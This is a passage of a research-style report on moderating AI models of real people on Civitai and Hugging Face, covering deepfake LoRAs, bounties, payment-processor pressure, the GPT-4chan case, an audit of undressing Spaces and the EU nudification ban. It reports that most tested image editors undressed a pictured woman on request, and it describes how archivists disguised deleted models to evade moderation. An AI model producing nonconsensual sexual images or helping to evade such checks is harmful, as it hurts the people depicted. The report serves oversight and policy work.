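The percentages exaggerate the difference between the sites, because the researchers counted only LoRAs on Civitai but all kinds of adapted model on Hugging Face, and LoRAs are the usual way to capture a face. Still, Civitai had nearly ten times as many of these models.

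Uploads rose sharply after the release of Flux in August 2024. In December, users added almost 2,400 models tagged "Celebrity", and 44 per cent of the new Flux LoRAs in the sample depicted real people.

About 96 per cent of the models in the hand-checked sample depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Forty-six showed people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. The "Celebrity" tag also covered some little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

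The 34,439 models came from 2,804 uploaders. Half uploaded only one model, and one person uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most prolific uploaders could help reduce the number of new models. That is reasonable, although the person with 975 models accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total.

The study is strong evidence that models of real people were easy to get, but weaker evidence of what people did with them. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Little can be concluded from these low numbers, since Civitai's rule gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. Some uploaders were franker in their descriptions, and one explained that the training pictures had been explicit, so the results tended to be too.

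### Fourteen months of bounties

Ghosh and her co-authors studied what users asked for by collecting 4,847 public bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025, which they describe as 14 months, though the dates are fifteen and a half months apart. Civitai rates images from PG to XXX, and the researchers counted a bounty as adult if any of its example images was rated R or higher. By this measure, 43 per cent of the bounties were adult. They then used a language model to check the text of the remaining bounties for adult requests, which raised the share to 48 per cent. In September 2024, adult requests began to make up more than half of each week's new bounties, and their share kept rising.

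"Adult" here doesn't always mean sexual, because Civitai's R rating also covers graphic violence. The researchers ran the example images through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged sexual content in 1,092 of the 4,704 bounties that had any images, or 23 per cent. Sexual requests were therefore common, but they may not have made up half of all requests.

The bounties were small, averaging $6.00 for adult content and $5.30 for everything else. Together they came to about $27,000, but the true total was higher because some requesters offered in the comments to pay several entrants.

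Requests were spread fairly widely among users. The most active 20 per cent of requesters posted 49 per cent of adult bounties, 53 per cent of the others and 56 per cent of those for deepfakes. The researchers' Gini coefficients, which would be 0 if everyone posted the same number and close to 1 if one person posted them all, were 0.37 for adult bounties, 0.41 for the others and 0.45 for deepfakes. These differences are modest, and because there were few deepfake bounties, a handful of very active requesters could explain the higher figure. Banning the busiest fifth of deepfake requesters would have left 44 per cent of the requests.

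The researchers found 323 bounties for deepfakes, 6.7 per cent of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men, mostly actors. Twenty-four were explicit, although Civitai's rule clearly forbade them.

The count of 24 is probably too low. The language model would not process explicit images, so the researchers gave it only the title and description of bounties that already had an adult rating. It would have missed any real person who was shown in the images but not identified in the text. The other 299 deepfake bounties may matter more, because a LoRA made for a request with innocent examples can also produce sexual images.

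Civitai put a notice on some bounties for real people that allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use and explained how the person could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice was missing from 41.7 per cent of the explicit deepfake bounties, though that is only ten of 24, and from about 43 of the 299 other deepfake bounties. The non-commercial condition was also odd, since the bounties offered a reward.

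Sometime between 17 and 22 August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people. Users kept posting them, and the researchers still found deepfake bounties on the site when they wrote their paper. They do not report how many bounties were posted before and after the ban, so the ban may have reduced the number without ending the practice.

### The spring of 2025 in order

Civitai says its payment problems began in January 2025. In a post that October, it told users that payment processors had given it a choice between removing all adult content and losing their service (Civitai, 2025).

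In April, Civitai tried a compromise. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes new bans on content showing incest, self-harm, several fetishes, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Creators could no longer earn money from content depicting real people, and Civitai made that content harder to find. These restrictions probably explain why Ding and colleagues date the outright ban on depicting real people to April.

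The compromise failed. In Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), dated 20 May, the company warned users that its card processor was about to leave. It urged them to buy Buzz or a year's membership while they could. The processor left on 22 May, a day before the deadline. On the same day Civitai announced that it was deleting all models and images of real people, and that it had to finish within the week. (404 Media's dates for the two announcements differ from Civitai's by a day.)

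Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency within days and bank transfers from American users the following week, and it expected card payments to return in June. But in October the company said it had gone five months without ordinary payment processing and had relied on gift cards and experiments with cryptocurrency.

### Payment companies, new laws and reporters

Civitai blamed payment companies in all of these announcements, and the timing supports that explanation. The site had kept its models of real people despite critical reporting since 2023, then removed them in the week it lost its card processor. Neither that processor nor the firms Civitai hoped would replace it have publicly given their own accounts, so the details come only from Civitai.

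The processors behind the January ultimatum objected to adult content in general, but Civitai explained that the ban on real people was a condition for continuing talks with specialist firms that take on riskier customers. Users asked in the comments why the company didn't reverse its recent rules, since they hadn't saved the card service. Civitai replied that the specialists wouldn't negotiate without those rules.

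These demands had little to do with consent. A firm that cared mainly about consent would have had no reason to object to a harmless picture of a politician or a LoRA a musician had made of his own face. Civitai deleted both kinds of content but kept pornography of invented people. A payment company has reason to prefer a broad rule, because its staff can check whether a site has models of real people much more easily than whether each person agreed.

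Civitai also mentioned new laws. The president had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that week, and the EU's AI Act has provisions on deepfakes. Neither law explains why the ban was so broad. The American law concerns intimate images, and its removal requirement would not take effect for another year, so Civitai didn't need to delete LoRAs whose example pictures showed people clothed in order to comply. The laws may have mattered indirectly by making payment companies more nervous.

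404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* names the outlet's own reporting as another cause of the ban. Reporters have an interest in that explanation, but an earlier episode supports it. Civitai introduced its filter on sexual requests that named celebrities the same day 404 Media published an investigation of the site. Users then temporarily could not make adult images in the generator, and Civitai looked for another company to run it. Press reports seem to have influenced Civitai mostly through its suppliers, which had less reason than Civitai to tolerate bad publicity. No similar evidence connects a particular article to the card processor's decision in 2025.

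### Whether users had a norm of their own

Some users did object to misuse. Ghosh and her co-authors describe a bounty for a deepfake where other users questioned the ethics of the request in the comments. The requester answered that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Nobody could verify this, but he evidently thought he owed them an explanation. On some model pages, uploaders asked people not to make or publish explicit images, though they took no technical steps to prevent this.

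These objections didn't cause the ban. Users were uploading more models of real people than ever in the months before it, and none of Civitai's announcements mentions members who wanted the models gone. When the company explained why its card processor was leaving, it blamed the processor's policy, "not anything users did". It told users it knew the ban would frustrate them.

A norm, in Bicchieri's sense, depends on what members of a group think others do and expect of them. Civitai's posts showed that the company regretted the rule and that payment firms had forced it to act, but they gave no sign that anyone on the site thought it wrong to make a LoRA of a stranger. A user who read them might obey the rule on Civitai but would have little reason to follow it anywhere else.

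The ban on child sexual abuse material, by comparison, was clear, backed by law and enforced by moderators who removed models. But the 400 blocked attempts mean some users still tried to break it, so its success may have depended as much on the moderators as on users' shared belief in the rule.

### Protest and an organised archive

Users mostly complained about what they were losing. After the earlier episode with the generator, one commenter claimed that 90 per cent of the site was adult content, and another said that without such content Civitai was just like any other site. In May 2025 users asked the company to undo its new rules.

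The number of people buying Buzz also fell, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Most of that drop could be due to the loss of card payments, since many people won't set up a cryptocurrency account to buy a few dollars' worth of Buzz. A Civitai creator who tracked activity on the site reported in *Beyond the Peak* (2025) that users published 12 per cent fewer generated images in the first four days of July than they averaged over the same days of the previous four months. That period was short and included a public holiday in the United States. Neither figure shows how many users left because of the rules.

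The most determined response was an archive of the site's models. According to 404 Media, users began organising it on Discord in early May, before the ban on real people, because they expected payment companies to force more deletions. Civitai then gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it removed them. This was fair to people who had made harmless models, but it also let the archivists copy the rest. By July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who used a shared program to copy models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

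404 Media found an archive on Hugging Face of more than 5,000 models that Civitai had deleted. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had studied Civitai, had given the outlet a list of at least 50,000 deleted models. The archive therefore held roughly a tenth of them, though the reporter may have missed some. Two of the archived models were of Vladimir Putin, which people might want for satire, but the vast majority were of famous women.

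The archivists gave their uploads uninformative names such as "Test model", so a search for an actress on Hugging Face would not find them. They then built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model by its name, old Civitai address or hash. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash. Each entry showed sample images and linked to the copies.

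The disguise suggests that the archivists expected Hugging Face to delete the models if its staff recognised them, but not that they thought the models were wrong. Like contributors to an open-source project, they had agreed on a goal, divided the work and taught newcomers how to help, but they did so to get around a rule.

Fewer people probably find the archive than used to browse Civitai. A visitor looking for landscapes could see a celebrity LoRA on Civitai's front page, while the archive mainly serves people who already know what they want. The ban therefore made the models harder to find by accident but did much less to stop determined users.

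The archive also shows that payment companies, which can quickly change the rules of a business that depends on them, have little influence over volunteers. They could put pressure on Civitai because it sold Buzz and memberships, but the archivists sold nothing, and Hugging Face let them store the files for free. Money had not been much of a motive for the uploaders on Civitai either, as they had earned very little in tips.

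Other users tried another commercial site for sharing models and making images. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that pressure from payment processors led this site to restrict pornographic models and models of celebrities too, though it called the restrictions temporary. Moving there did little for people who wanted a large, convenient site with a built-in generator. Forum bans had sent people to independent sites with looser rules, but payment companies can put the same pressure on every commercial site that takes cards.

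### Licence terms as another outside pressure

Like payment companies, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, changed what Civitai allowed. In July 2025 it changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit content. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was removing Stability's core models from its generator to comply.

This supports the argument that licence terms influence companies even when anonymous users ignore them. Civitai, which had a known address and ran a generator on its own servers, chose to comply without Stability having to sue.

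### Two sites instead of one

In October 2025, Civitai stopped trying to satisfy ordinary card processors with a single site. It turned Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of the main site, into a separate one for safe-for-work content, where users could pay by card. The main site kept its adult content. The company also split Buzz into three colours:

| Buzz | How users got it | What they could generate with it |
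|---|---|---|
| Blue | Free, from activity and rewards | Safe-for-work content on either site |
| Green | By card, on Civitai Green | Safe-for-work content on Civitai Green |
| Yellow | By purchase without ordinary card payments, or from other users | Any permitted content on the main site, including adult content |

Civitai said it limited Blue Buzz partly for a financial reason and partly to stop people from testing harmful requests against its filters for free. But users could still spend Blue Buzz on training LoRAs, because Civitai classed training as safe-for-work activity. Its old rule on real people had also restricted pictures more tightly than the tools for making them.

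The company also announced a plan for software that would let anyone run a Civitai community with its own rules. It wanted to make it impossible for a payment processor or government to shut down creative AI. If the plan succeeded, each community would have to set its own limits on the use of real people's likenesses, and payment companies would have far less power to impose them.

In April 2026 Civitai swapped the roles of its addresses. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that civitai.com became the safe-for-work site and adult content moved to civitai.red, largely because of payment processors. The payment companies thus got something close to what they had asked for in January 2025, but only on the address most people know.

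Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's weekly announcements, records a November 2026 change that lets creators give one model a different title, description and cover on civitai.com and civitai.red. The files, downloads and reviews are the same on both sites. Civitai checks the civitai.com version of the page for adult content, so that page can leave out a model's adult uses while the civitai.red page advertises them.

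Each site has its own terms of service. In September 2026 Civitai loosened those of civitai.red slightly by dropping the rule against sexual content involving mind-altered states, a subject it had banned under pressure in April 2025. It kept its bans on drugs in sexual content and on nonconsensual scenes. In October it tightened the rules on minors on both sites. The company's summaries of these revisions don't mention real people, so the May 2025 ban on depicting them seems to remain in force.

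Civitai has also begun to enforce some of the terms of other companies' licences. Since October 2026 its generator on civitai.red has put an "SFW only" badge on models whose licences forbid adult content. That month Civitai also began refusing uploads identical to a model that another creator already had on the site. This is meant to protect creators from copying, but the same kind of file comparison could also catch unaltered copies of models that a site has deleted for depicting real people.

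Civitai now gives users more ways to contest penalties. Banned users can appeal through a form on the site, and the owner of a removed model gets a link to that model's appeal. When Civitai removes something for breaking its terms, it now tells the owner which rule was involved. Before, it said only that the model had broken the terms. Naming the rule helps users learn what the rules mean.

Users can still post bounties, and since November 2026 they can also hire a creator directly for custom work such as a LoRA. Civitai holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the result, then pays the creator 48 hours later. The ban on depicting real people presumably covers this work, but other users may find it harder to notice breaches. Commenters could challenge the man with the deepfake bounty because his request was public.

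## Hugging Face: a consent rule on an open hosting platform

Hugging Face, where Civitai's archivists stored their copies, has no outright ban on models of real people. Its rule on sexual content depends on consent, but an uploaded file includes no proof of consent. In July 2026 the site held more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, its browser-based demos.

### GPT-4chan, a case without a rule

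Hugging Face launched its hosting service with no public terms, community guidelines or content policy. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, banned misleading and unlawful content and let the company remove anything at its discretion. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale describe a 2022 dispute that tested those terms.

In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, trained an open language model called GPT-J on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run a bot that posted on the board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a demo.

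Other researchers reacted before the company did. A graduate student ran the demo four times on harmless tweets and described the results on the model's public discussion page. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence that was probably about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several well-known researchers argued that the model had already caused harm or was very likely to, that it was unethical to deploy the bot on 4chan's users, and that Kilcher had known it would cause controversy.

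Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion. He disapproved of the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo and one-click deployment, to make the model harder for people without technical skill to use. Staff eventually blocked all access. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale note that people could use such a model to study hate speech as well as to spread it.

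Criticism from colleagues could influence both sides in this case, because Kilcher published under his own name in a field where reputation counts and Hugging Face had built its business on researchers. The critics may not have decided the outcome, since Delangue disliked the experiment himself and the staff might have blocked the model without them. The block did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Similar criticism would probably have little effect on a pseudonymous user who uploads a LoRA of an actress under the name "Test model".

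### The consent rule

The company published a fuller policy in August 2022. It set clear rules for comments, but for models and datasets it only invited public feedback. In June 2023 Hugging Face replaced that policy with a single list of restricted content covering everything on the site. The list included all sexual content involving minors and sexual content made "without explicit consent of the people represented".

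Hugging Face explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that a focus on consent respects each person's agency and experience, and that this matters more while the law is still changing. It wanted the policy to cover consent both to what users see and to how the site's content represents people. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, quotes a newer passage in which the company says it will treat consent as "a core value" when judging material the list doesn't mention.

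According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that people could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The summary includes no such duty for sexual images of adults, so someone who uploads an image editor seems to need a plan to protect children but can leave the protection of adults to moderators.

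The consent rule is easier to apply to pictures than to models. A LoRA of an actress is not itself a sexual image, and as 404 Media pointed out when it found the Civitai archive, such models produce sexual content only if people choose to make it. To remove one under the rule, staff have to decide that its uploader meant it for making sexual content or that somebody has used it that way.

### Judging a file that nobody can read

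A moderator can look at a picture and see what it shows, but a model file is a long list of numbers. Moderators find out what a model can do only by running it, and then only for the requests they try. The training pictures would offer a clue, but uploaders don't have to publish them.

Models can also contain material that their hosts can't see. Researchers have shown that GPT-J memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, and users can recover some of it with the right prompt. Gorwa and Veale add that a model can assemble a profile of a living person from scattered sources, or imitate a voice saying words that nobody recorded. British law on child sexual abuse material already covers data that a computer could convert into an indecent image, and they believe some models would qualify under some conditions. For intimate images of adults, they ask whether a model counts as an image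 once someone publishes a prompt that produces one, or merely because it could produce one.

The other difficulty is that general models have lawful uses. A model that can undress a colleague in a photograph can also remove a stranger from a wedding picture. Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which staff could act against a model and match each to a legal standard. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to NCII.

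| Ground for acting | Similar legal standard | What staff would need | Weakness with NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker intended a harmful use | Intent | The model's title and description | Uploaders can choose dull names |
| Someone has misused the model | Knowledge | Evidence of what users did | Nobody can watch downloaded copies |
| Misuse is likely, given what the model can do | Strict liability | Tests of the model | Many useful general models would fail |

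Gorwa and Veale think that, among the grounds for restricting content, intended use is the easiest for staff to judge, while the others take money and expertise to assess. Hugging Face's 2023 list of restricted content mixed these grounds, covering some content because of the purpose it was "created for" and other content because it harms people.

Spaces should be easier to supervise than downloads, because requests to them pass through a server. Some Spaces run on hardware that Hugging Face rents out by the hour.

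### Reports, gates and removals

Most enforcement starts with a user's report. To report a model or a Space, the user clicks a menu, chooses an ethical, legal, technical or other reason, and writes a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion on the page, whereas reports about comments go to the moderation team.

Public reports support a community norm because other users can read the complaint, add evidence and see how staff respond, much as they did with GPT-4chan. But a woman who finds a sexual model of herself may not want to open a public thread, because it would draw attention to the file and perhaps connect it to her name.

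Staff also post warnings on these pages. One staff member told a Space's author that several people had complained about content uploaded and stored there (no-mad, in *Illegal or restricted content*). The staff member explained that the author might not control what visitors did but was still responsible for keeping the Space within the law and the site's rules, asked for guardrails, and suggested that the Space stop storing all the pictures it produced. Not storing the pictures would reduce the risk of leaks and of illegal files on the site's servers, but visitors could still make them, and outsiders would have less evidence of what they made.

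Uploaders on Hugging Face can also gate a model themselves, so that people must accept its licence and share contact details before downloading it. Gorwa and Veale explain that a contract is easier to enforce if users have clicked to accept it than if the terms only appear on a page. Gating therefore partly answers the objection that people who download a model may never have agreed to its terms, though it doesn't cover people who get the file from someone else. Careless or hostile uploaders can leave a model ungated, or gate it without changing what it does.

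Staff can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can appeal. In August 2023, staff disabled a model that apparently let people make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever they liked. They relied on a licence for one of the programs behind the model, which prohibited any political activity. Hugging Face at first hid details of the takedown request, then said after press coverage that the rights holder had sent it. GitHub had received similar demands from the Chinese authorities in 2021 but apparently refused to remove the programs worldwide.

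Licence terms can therefore have some force when a hosting site chooses to enforce them. This case also shows the danger of enforcement, because singing politicians are a common form of satire and the ban on political use came from a developer rather than from site policy. Gorwa and Veale point out that Hugging Face has no fixed list of licences it will enforce, so its staff may have to interpret any vague condition a developer writes.

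The company has been less thorough with models that clearly broke its consent rule. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models for making pornographic images of famous women. Another model, stored among pornographic ones, depicted an actress, and its description mentioned a film released when she was 15. The pornographic models had explicit file names, so staff could have recognised their purpose without testing them. After the article's reporter flagged models in July 2025, Hugging Face removed some but not all of them.

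### The July 2026 audit

AI Forensics examined Spaces to see whether their authors had added filters, whether the underlying models would undress a person, and what visitors requested.

To look for filters, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, on 25 June 2026. A language model, GLM-5.2, then read the source code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published. Only 3 per cent checked the finished pictures, and none checked the visitor's words or photographs. Most of the checks used Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which visitors to a Space can't remove.

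The 3 per cent covers only filters that authors wrote into their own code. If a Space sends its requests to another company's model, that company may have a filter that the code doesn't show. The result is more worrying because the sample consists of popular Spaces, which one might expect to be better maintained.

Next, the researchers identified the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and gave each the same short request to undress the woman in a picture. The woman was AI-generated, to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan notes that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests. The test was small, with only one request per model, but the researchers used no tricks, so a visitor would need no special skill to get the same result.

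Finally, AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the site for a week and recorded what people typed and uploaded. Visitors received an error message instead of a picture. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which the researchers sorted with Google's Gemma 4 model. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Finding | Percentage of | Approximate number |
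|---|---|---|
| 73 per cent were sexual | All 1,081 requests | 790 |
| 83 per cent sought to undress or sexualise the person shown | Sexual requests | 655 |
| 95 per cent of those people were women | Requests to undress or sexualise someone | 620 |
| 6.7 per cent targeted a minor | Sexual requests | 53 |
| 3.6 per cent involved a recognisable person | All requests | 39 |

Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture therefore made up about 61 per cent of everything visitors sent. Children were the targets of 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, or about 4.9 per cent of all requests. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a later technical note by Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), gives the share of all queries targeting children as "up to 4.5%". The gap is too large to come from rounding, and the note doesn't explain it, but it amounts to only four or five requests.

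The note also says that 96 per cent of the requests for NCII involved people who weren't public figures, whereas the audit reported that 3.6 per cent of all requests involved public figures. By either measure, celebrities were much rarer than on 4chan's Adult Requests board, though Cui and colleagues defined a celebrity differently.

### What the audit can and cannot establish

AI Forensics calls 73 per cent a lower bound for the share of explicit content that Spaces like these handle, because it had not advertised its own Spaces as tools for making nudes. That is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise themselves that way, but less convincing for ordinary image editors. Someone whose sexual request produced an error might reword it and try again, and each attempt would count as another request, while someone who only wanted to sharpen an old photograph might switch to another tool. People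 whom the mainstream chatbots had refused also had a particular reason to try an unknown editor.

To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers kept no account names or internet addresses, so nobody can tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests. The 73 per cent figure measures one week's traffic on a few Spaces, not the interests of Hugging Face's users in general.

Gemma's sorting adds more uncertainty. The researchers checked some of its decisions by hand but published no error rate, and they acknowledge that some classifications may be wrong. The category of minors is probably the least reliable, because even people find it hard to guess age from a photograph. The researchers also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Some may have shown invented characters or the users themselves, so the roughly 655 requests to undress or sexualise someone are best read as an upper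 limit on attempts to make NCII from a photograph during that week. These uncertainties don't affect the evidence that the Spaces lacked filters.

In its audit, AI Forensics also found users posting comparisons of undressing services, which it likens to a shopping guide. Users scored each service on price, anatomical accuracy and how well it preserved the victim's face. Moderators can read these posts without running a model. The posts also suggest that some users expect little disapproval on the site, though AI Forensics does not report how many there were or whether other users objected.

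### Hugging Face's answer and a proposed test

Hassan's letter is dated 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its findings. According to her summary, Hugging Face admitted to the magazine *WIRED* that there was a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on it. It also said that it would not be technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

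She asked Delangue what technical limits he meant and whether the company had ever tried. She also asked how staff reviewed Spaces before publication, how many they had identified as able to make NCII, how many they had removed, and how people could report to the company that someone had used its tools to make sexual images of them. She set a deadline of 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

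AI Forensics answered the technical objection on 5 August with a working prototype. The system described by Bouchaud and Faddoul tests the Spaces themselves and doesn't monitor visitors:

1. It sends a Space a picture of a person and a request to undress them.
2. It checks whether the result contains sexual content.
3. It compares the face in the result with the face in the original picture.
4. If the result is sexual and the face is still the same, it marks the Space as able to make NCII.

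The comparison of faces matters because Bouchaud and Faddoul would not object to a Space that produces explicit pictures of invented people.

Some critics of the audit had argued that Spaces can't be moderated because they run whatever code their creators write. Bouchaud and Faddoul reply that 83 per cent of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces (about 46) use Gradio, a toolkit for building demos that lets other programs send requests to almost any application made with it. An automatic test could therefore reach most of these popular Spaces. They ran a prototype of this test on the site in August and found several Spaces that could undress people.

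They acknowledge that somebody must choose how similar two faces have to be to count as the same person, and that nudity detectors miss some abuse, such as requests to pose a clothed woman sexually. The test also misses images of celebrities that a model can generate without a photograph. An uploader could presumably evade the test by recognising the test picture, although that takes more effort than ignoring the rules does now.

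The proposal replaces a difficult judgement about the author's intentions with a test of what a Space can do. That makes enforcement easier, but ordinary image editors would also fail the test. If the first nine models are any guide, most of the leading image-editing Spaces would fail. Hugging Face would then have to remove many of its most popular tools or require their developers to add filters. Requiring filters seems much the better choice, because the Spaces could still edit wedding pictures, and only adults who want to edit sexual pictures of themselves would lose much.

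Later in 2026 the company's enforcement was still uneven, at least on another subject, cyberattacks. In early October it removed a version of a language model that the uploader had advertised for such attacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that the same uploader still offered other models with their safeguards removed, one of them behind an access gate. The platform also hosted other people's models for offensive hacking, although its policy prohibits models designed to break into computers. The company didn't tell him why it had removed only one. He argues that its approach matters even more now that the chip company Nvidia has made a deal to buy it.

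### What the European ban requires

In the European Union, the question is now partly legal. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026), a law amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. Its ban on AI systems that make NCII took effect as scheduled on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* confirms. Nobody may sell, supply or use such a system in the EU.

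The text that Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes treats suppliers and users differently. A supplier breaks the law in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and correct misuse.

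A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the image, so agreeing to a LoRA of one's face is not enough. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

Stan wrote in July that a ban on apps would miss the tools hosted further upstream. The final wording is broader and also covers general-purpose image generators without adequate safeguards, as Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* emphasises. Someone who publishes an image-editing Space that undresses people on request, with no filter, seems to fit that description quite well. The audit's test would help a regulator show that the result was foreseeable, but a single request to each model doesn't show that it was repeatable.

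It is less clear whether the AI Act's ban covers people who upload models without a Space. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights group, explains that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned systems. He thinks the ban may cover someone who turns a general model into a finished tool for undressing people, but that it isn't obvious whether it covers someone who only distributes weights. The law covers AI "systems", and a file of weights does nothing until somebody builds a program around it. Shultz and colleagues wanted the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

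The provisions that Jarovsky quotes don't mention hosting platforms. Before the ban existed, Gorwa and Veale argued that the AI Act would not treat a site like Hugging Face as a developer or a user of the models it hosts. It might count as a distributor, but that would conflict with EU rules that generally protect hosts from liability for user uploads until someone notifies them. They still expected regulators to be able to order hosts to remove particular systems. So the ban probably affects Hugging Face mainly through orders about individual Spaces, unless a court decides that the company supplies Spaces itself because it runs them on its own service. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so it could still clarify this.

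On 2 December the European Commission sent its first inquiries to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, not to Hugging Face, asking what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably well below that size when they wrote. A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but those sites are much easier targets than a general-purpose host like Hugging Face.

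The Digital Services Act may still affect smaller platforms, because it requires them to apply their own terms in a proportionate way. Without deciding whether Hugging Face is a supplier under the AI Act, a regulator could ask the company why it prohibits sexual content made without consent but lets popular Spaces produce it on request.
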